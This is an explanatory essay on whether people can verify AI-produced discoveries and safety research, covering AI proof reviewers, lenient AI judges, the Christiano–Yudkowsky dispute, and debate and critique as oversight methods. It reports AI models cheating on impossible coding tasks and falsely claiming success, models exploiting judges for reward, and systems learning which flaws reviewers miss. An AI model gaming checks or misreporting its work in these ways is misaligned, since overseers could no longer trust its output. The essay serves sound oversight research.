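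The researchers also ran OSVERIFY, with stronger models, on 11 of OpenAI's preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem. In all 11 it found mistakes that OpenAI's own models had missed, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after the mistakes were corrected, so a referee would have been right to call the proofs faulty but wrong to call the theorems false. In another test, OSVERIFY found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. The human authors had overlooked it, as had other AI models in 12 rounds of review.

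Even a proof that deserves rejection may contain a good idea. The mathematician Marc Lackenby found a usable strategy in a proof that an AI reviewer had rejected. He would have missed it if experts had been shown only the proofs that passed. Machine reviewers are therefore more useful when they identify exactly where a proof seems to fail, as OSVERIFY does, so that a specialist can judge whether the problem is fatal.

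AI judges have the opposite fault when they assess scientific hypotheses. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 language models to suggest hypotheses about puzzles from recent papers, mostly in biology and medicine. The scientists who wrote the papers then rated the suggestions, providing 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The researchers also had three AI systems rate suggestions using the same instructions, and compared their ratings with the scientists'.

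Scientists gave weak hypotheses very low marks, whereas the AI judges rated almost everything as acceptable. Correlations between the scientists' scores and the AI judges' scores never exceeded 0.35. Telling the AI judges to use extreme scores helped only slightly. The AI judges also favoured work by other models. For example, on a scale from 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the scientists' hypotheses 4.36.

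Nobody has tested most of these hypotheses, so the study cannot show that the scientists were right to mark some of them down. It does show that a high score from an AI judge is weak evidence for a hypothesis, because the judge would give a decent score to nearly anything. A reviewer that searches for specific errors in a proof is more useful, because experts can check each error it reports.

Bao and colleagues also found that more highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, even after the study accounted for how novel, feasible and likely to be true they had rated each one. These scientists might have been biased against following a machine's suggestion, or they might have had better projects of their own. Either way, a good hypothesis could go untested even though the scientist who saw it thought well of it.

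### Has anyone rejected a correct AI result for long?

There is no documented case of experts judging a correct AI result to be wrong and holding that view for long. In most of the recorded mistakes, people overrated AI results. OpenAI overstated what its model had done on the Erdős problems in 2025, accepted a wrong answer in the first round of First Proof, and posted three manuscripts that it had to withdraw.

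This is encouraging, but the record is too short to show how well experts judge AI results. Experts misjudged Heegner's proof for more than a decade, and Voevodsky defended his theorem for 15 years after Simpson's refutation. If a specialist wrongly dismissed an AI proof this summer, the mistake might go unnoticed until someone proved the theorem in another way.

The best-known AI results also had an advantage that most papers lack, because companies usually ask their own mathematicians to check an important result before announcing it. In August, for instance, Anthropic had Alpöge and Ralph Furman examine a result by Claude about the zeros of the zeta function, while another employee worked with Claude on a formal proof. The result had already passed one review when outside experts saw it, so they had good reason to take it seriously.

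A correct result is more likely to go unrecognized among the roughly 400 October manuscripts that came without Lean code. Sawin spent a weekend on the unit distance proof. If each of these manuscripts needed as much attention, reading them all would take about 800 days of specialists' time, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. No one person has the expertise to judge them all.

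## Is checking a discovery easier than making it?

Checking a discovery usually takes much less work than making it. Specialists would need years to read the manuscripts OpenAI posted in October 2026, but some of the problems in them had been open for decades. Many people who work on AI safety hope this difference will let humans supervise systems more capable than they are, while others think such supervision will fail for the most important results.

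### Factoring and the class NP

The number 136,117,223,861 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 10,000 attempts, because the smaller factor, 104,729, is the 10,000th prime. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 104,729 × 1,299,709. Faster factoring methods exist, but the gap between factoring and multiplying widens as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows how an ordinary computer could recover them from the product in any practical amount of time.

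Computer scientists describe this gap with a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does this number have a factor between 2 and k?" belongs to NP because the factor is a certificate. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

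The question "Does this statement have a formal proof of at most n lines?" is also in NP, if the time allowed for checking grows with n. The formal proof is the certificate, which is why volunteers could check seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis in a day. A proof written for people is not a certificate in this sense and can take much longer to check. Bryan Birch needed more than a year to check Heegner's.

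### Wentworth's halting example

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that this argument is nearly circular. A problem is in NP only if its answers are easy to check, so NP cannot show that answers are easy to check in general.

His counterexample starts with the task of writing a computer program that eventually halts. This is trivial, since a program can just print the number 1 and stop. The checker's task is to decide whether a given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. If such a checker existed, one could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would loop forever if the prediction was "halts" and stop if it was "loops", so the checker would be wrong in either case.

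Critics replied that someone who asks for a halting program only has to judge the program they are given. If it searches for a proof that 0 = 1 and stops when it finds one, they can reject it and ask for a program that obviously halts. Producing one example is also a different problem from classifying all examples. For a fixed yes-or-no question, checking a proposed answer is never harder than solving the question, because the checker can ignore the proposed answer and solve it from scratch.

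Handing work back is a safeguard only if the checker notices that they cannot judge it. Wentworth worries that someone could supply a program that seems obvious to halt but doesn't. His critics replied that in computer security, confirming that software has no vulnerability is hard, but when someone points one out, others can usually confirm it, if necessary by carrying out the attack. In NP terms, the claim that a vulnerability exists has a short certificate, which the claim that the software is secure may lack. The critics also cited a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople can quickly recognize many of the winning tricks once someone has explained them.

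Wentworth was not persuaded. He pointed out that juries often get it wrong even though each lawyer can explain what is wrong with the other's case. He also thinks that most practical questions are not in NP because nobody can write down the test. A shopper who wants the refrigerator that best serves their long-term values could not say what a certificate would look like, and a faster computer would not help. This argument seems to me stronger than his halting example, which depends on having to judge every program, while the shopper has only one decision to make.

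### Could people recognize good alignment research?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AI companies hope to have AI do much of this research, which will help only if people can tell good work from bad. In 2022, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out opposite views on whether people can do so.

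In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky claims that no AI output is both "humanly checkable" and powerful enough to make the world safe. He argues that a system better than people in some field will consider options they would not think of, and its plans will work through parts of the world they do not understand. He compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because they don't know the physics it relies on. He adds that if people could foresee everything a plan would do, its author would have to be weaker than they are in that field.

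Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called this view probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in practical research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When a reader asked for examples, he mentioned computer chips, which a buyer can test without knowing how to design them, and physics, where confirming that general relativity fits the observations is far easier than inventing the theory. He added that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to produce one.

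The chip and the physics theory are weaker evidence than they look, because people check them mostly by testing. A buyer runs programs on the chip, and astronomers measure how starlight bends. The example from computer science is closer to alignment research, since people judge the idea by thinking about it. The unit distance result also supports Christiano's view, since experts failed to find it for decades but confirmed it within days once it was found. However, a proof is easier to judge than a claim about how a future AI system will behave.

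Yudkowsky's main evidence is the alignment field itself, which he wrote has no "recognition function" for telling real progress from noise. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares add that the field has failed to tell good plans from bad ones. They say it failed even though humans wrote all the plans, nobody was trying to fool anyone, and people had years to think. This evidence depends on Yudkowsky and Soares being right about which plans are bad, and Christiano disputes many of those judgements. The disagreement shows that at least one side includes experts who can't recognize good alignment research, but not which side.

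Yudkowsky and Soares give a less disputed example from computer security. A 2011 comic strip explained that four common words make a better password than a short jumble of letters, digits and symbols. Four words chosen at random from a list of 2,048 give 2⁴⁴ possibilities, which would take about 550 years to try at 1,000 guesses a second. By the comic's estimate, the jumble has 2²⁸ possibilities, which would take three days. The person who wrote the official American guidelines recommending such jumbles apologized in 2017, but many banks still required them in 2025. The calculation takes a minute to check, and the banks employ people who could do it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that executives could not tell which expert to believe. They also admit that the banks may have had little to gain from better passwords, so the example is only moderate evidence.

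Christiano expects developers to train some AI systems to find convincing objections to other systems' proposals, so that people only have to judge the objections, rather than relying on one person to read and approve each proposal. Yudkowsky thinks that systems able to do alignment research would also be able to manipulate people well enough to make this checking pointless. Christiano replies that either ability could come first, but he expects it to be research, because developers will train systems mainly for research and give them tools for it.

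The two men therefore disagree mostly about whether someone can always explain a serious flaw in a form that people can check. This question is more urgent because Christiano agrees that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures in the market will not force them to solve it in time.

### When mistakes surface too late

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute develop this last point in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the new system is to be scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the AI doing the research is not scheming.

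Some of the work is easy to judge, such as whether a program runs. Other parts are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a test of today's model reveals about a more capable successor. Developers cannot put the successor in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they must rely on indirect measures such as honesty tests. If people train an AI system on their own judgements of such tasks, it will learn to produce work they approve of, including work with errors they do not notice.

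Another such task is combining evidence. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies all clear it. Each study always clears a safe model and clears a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. But suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, in which case all ten would clear any model. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 41, roughly a hundred times higher, even though nobody has made a mistake in any individual study. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when copies of one AI model write all the studies.

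They also expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to spot than those in human research. For example, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. Few reviewers would look for this mistake because few human researchers would make it. Some current failures are much cruder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. People can catch these failures because they know the tasks are impossible.

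Science has often survived bad judgement because later experiments exposed it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it, and physicists abandoned the idea after Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Similarly, magnetic stripes on the sea floor showed that geologists had been wrong to reject continental drift. Bowkis and colleagues point out that evidence corrects errors less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test. In alignment, researchers may discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after a dangerous system has been released.

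Christiano thinks this leaves plenty of room for learning, because researchers can study small-scale versions of alignment failures, including deception, before any system is dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues do not deny this, but they doubt that methods tested on systems weaker than people will keep working on stronger ones. They have not tested this experimentally, and nobody has yet shown that a published safety assessment failed in this way.

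### The costs of the two errors

When experts wrongly reject a discovery, it is wasted, at least for a time. Heegner's critics delayed the use of his methods, though his paper remained available for someone to read properly later. But wrongly accepting a safety claim may put a dangerous system into use, and the result may be impossible to undo.

This difference affects how sure a judge should be. Let p be the probability that a claim is correct, B the benefit of accepting it if it is, and C the harm of accepting it if it is not. Accepting is worthwhile on average only if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

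p > C/(B + C).

The judge needs to be just over 50 per cent sure if the harm and the benefit are equal, and more than 99.9 per cent sure if the harm is a thousand times greater. After four years, the referees of the proof of the Kepler conjecture were only 99 per cent sure.

A strict standard also has drawbacks. Rejecting a sound safety method may leave a company using a worse one, and reviewers who reject everything will not stop a company determined to release its system. But a reviewer can reconsider a rejected method later. So it makes sense to be much stricter with a safety case than with a paper on combinatorics, even if that means rejecting more good work.

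### Honest authors and persuasive systems

Hardly any of the historical cases involve an author who chose an argument because readers would accept it. Heegner wrote obscurely, Royen published in a journal that few experts read, and Voevodsky believed his false theorem. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how people will judge an AI system that does choose arguments that way.

Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 proposals, ten of them sound, and approve nine of the ten. If honest people wrote the rest, their mistakes fall more or less at random, and the reviewers might approve 1 per cent of the flawed proposals, or about ten. Roughly half of the approved proposals are then sound. Now suppose the flawed proposals come from a system that has learned from thousands of earlier verdicts which mistakes these reviewers miss. The reviewers, though just as careful, might approve 30 per cent of them,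 or about 297, and only about 3 per cent of the approved proposals would then be sound. This can happen even if the system does not intend to deceive anyone.

The history of false rejection may also overstate the risk that experts will reject correct AI results. Much of the trouble came from authors who explained themselves badly or did not seek out the right readers. A persuasive AI system could avoid both problems, so its correct results might be accepted more readily than Heegner's were. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how its wrong results could be accepted too. Developers who keep asking for new plans until they can't find a flaw may end up with a plan that is too complicated for them to see what is wrong with it.

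### Discoveries that nobody can use

A correct result can also go to waste because nobody understands it well enough to apply it. In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Carter (2026) warns that AI systems may express discoveries in concepts that do not match ours. A treatment has to pass through laboratories, clinical trials and regulators, where people need to know what to make, measure or approve. If they can't work this out, the discovery stays buried among millions of other AI-written results.

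Carter starts from chess, where players trust programs whose moves they cannot fully explain. But players can see that the programs win, while no one can see whether a scientific claim is right until someone tests it. He also mentions metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed for about 70 years without fully understanding how it works. This partly counts against his worry, because people can use a discovery they don't understand if they can test whether it works. Carter answers that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, so doctors knew where it came from and what it did in patients, whereas an AI result might have no such history.

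As remedies, he proposes archives built for AI findings and AI systems that explain results instead of producing them. The attempt to teach AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters was a small experiment with the second remedy, and it had mixed results.

For now, a simpler obstacle is that many developers do not publish enough for others to check their systems' results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined a small sample of 24 systems that carry out research, mostly in computing. Developers had released the code for 83 per cent of the systems, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. Only 38 per cent reported any method of checking that a result was new. Publishing the missing records would be much easier than making sense of alien concepts.

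### How debate and critique are meant to help

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. In one such method, critique, an AI system points out possible flaws and a person decides whether they are real. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites an early experiment in which people who saw AI critiques of a summary found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone.

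In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. If an argument has 1,024 steps and one is wrong, the defender states what the argument has established by the halfway point, and the critic chooses the half that contains the mistake. They then split that half in the same way. After ten rounds, the judge has to check only the one remaining step.

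This works only if the critic can find the mistake. In what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, a critic has good reason to think the conclusion is false but cannot say which step fails. Carlos Simpson was in that position with Voevodsky's theorem, and others took 22 years to locate the fault. Recchia and colleagues also warn that a debater may do better by defending the answer that is easiest to argue for than the one it considers most likely. They published sets of solutions with the errors marked, so researchers can test whether judges reject a flawed solution for the right reason.

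### What the experiments found

Two recent studies compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI adviser, which may argue for the wrong answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used little-known facts about ten technologies and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

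| Study | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream views | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream views | One adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

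Debate helped in both studies, while a single adviser made the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study less accurate and made no clear difference in the other study. But judges who had followed a debate in the second study were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. Their final score was 57.6 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent for judges with a single adviser, and this difference could be due to chance because the groups were small (the percentages fit 92 judges for debate and 80 for the single adviser). Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but their own statistical test does not support this.

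People usually get one answer from one model, which is the arrangement that did worse. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments many judges went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. It proposes having the person carry out checks over several rounds, and bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs it incorrectly. If a false claim survived each round at most 40 per cent of the time, and the rounds were independent, it would survive ten rounds at most about once in 10,000 tries. But a system that had found a person's blind spot could exploit it in every round, so the rounds would not be independent.

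Results are more mixed when a weaker AI model is the judge. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason. In its experiments, one model solved programming or logic problems and another criticized the solutions. Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

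In the pairings where debate helped, it reduced false acceptance by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false rejection roughly unchanged. Reducing false acceptance is more useful for safety than reducing false rejection. It is also more useful for training, because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to repeat it, which is worse than missing a chance to learn from a right one. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave almost all the benefit and that further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

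Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate still works when models are trained to win. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model on mathematics problems and used a weaker model as the judge, whose verdicts set the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap.

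The critic, which was rewarded for winning, also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early runs its critiques kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem, causing false rejections. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they concede that some real flaws take longer to explain. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes instead that the AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check.

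All these experiments used questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have scored the judges. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the methods will carry over to safety assessments. Debate can narrow a deductive argument down to one disputed step, but a safety assessment weighs many uncertain pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw, and existing methods have no good way to combine them. Dividing an assessment into smaller questions will also still leave some that need judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing new methods on problems that only experts can judge, so that the experts' answers show whether a method helped.
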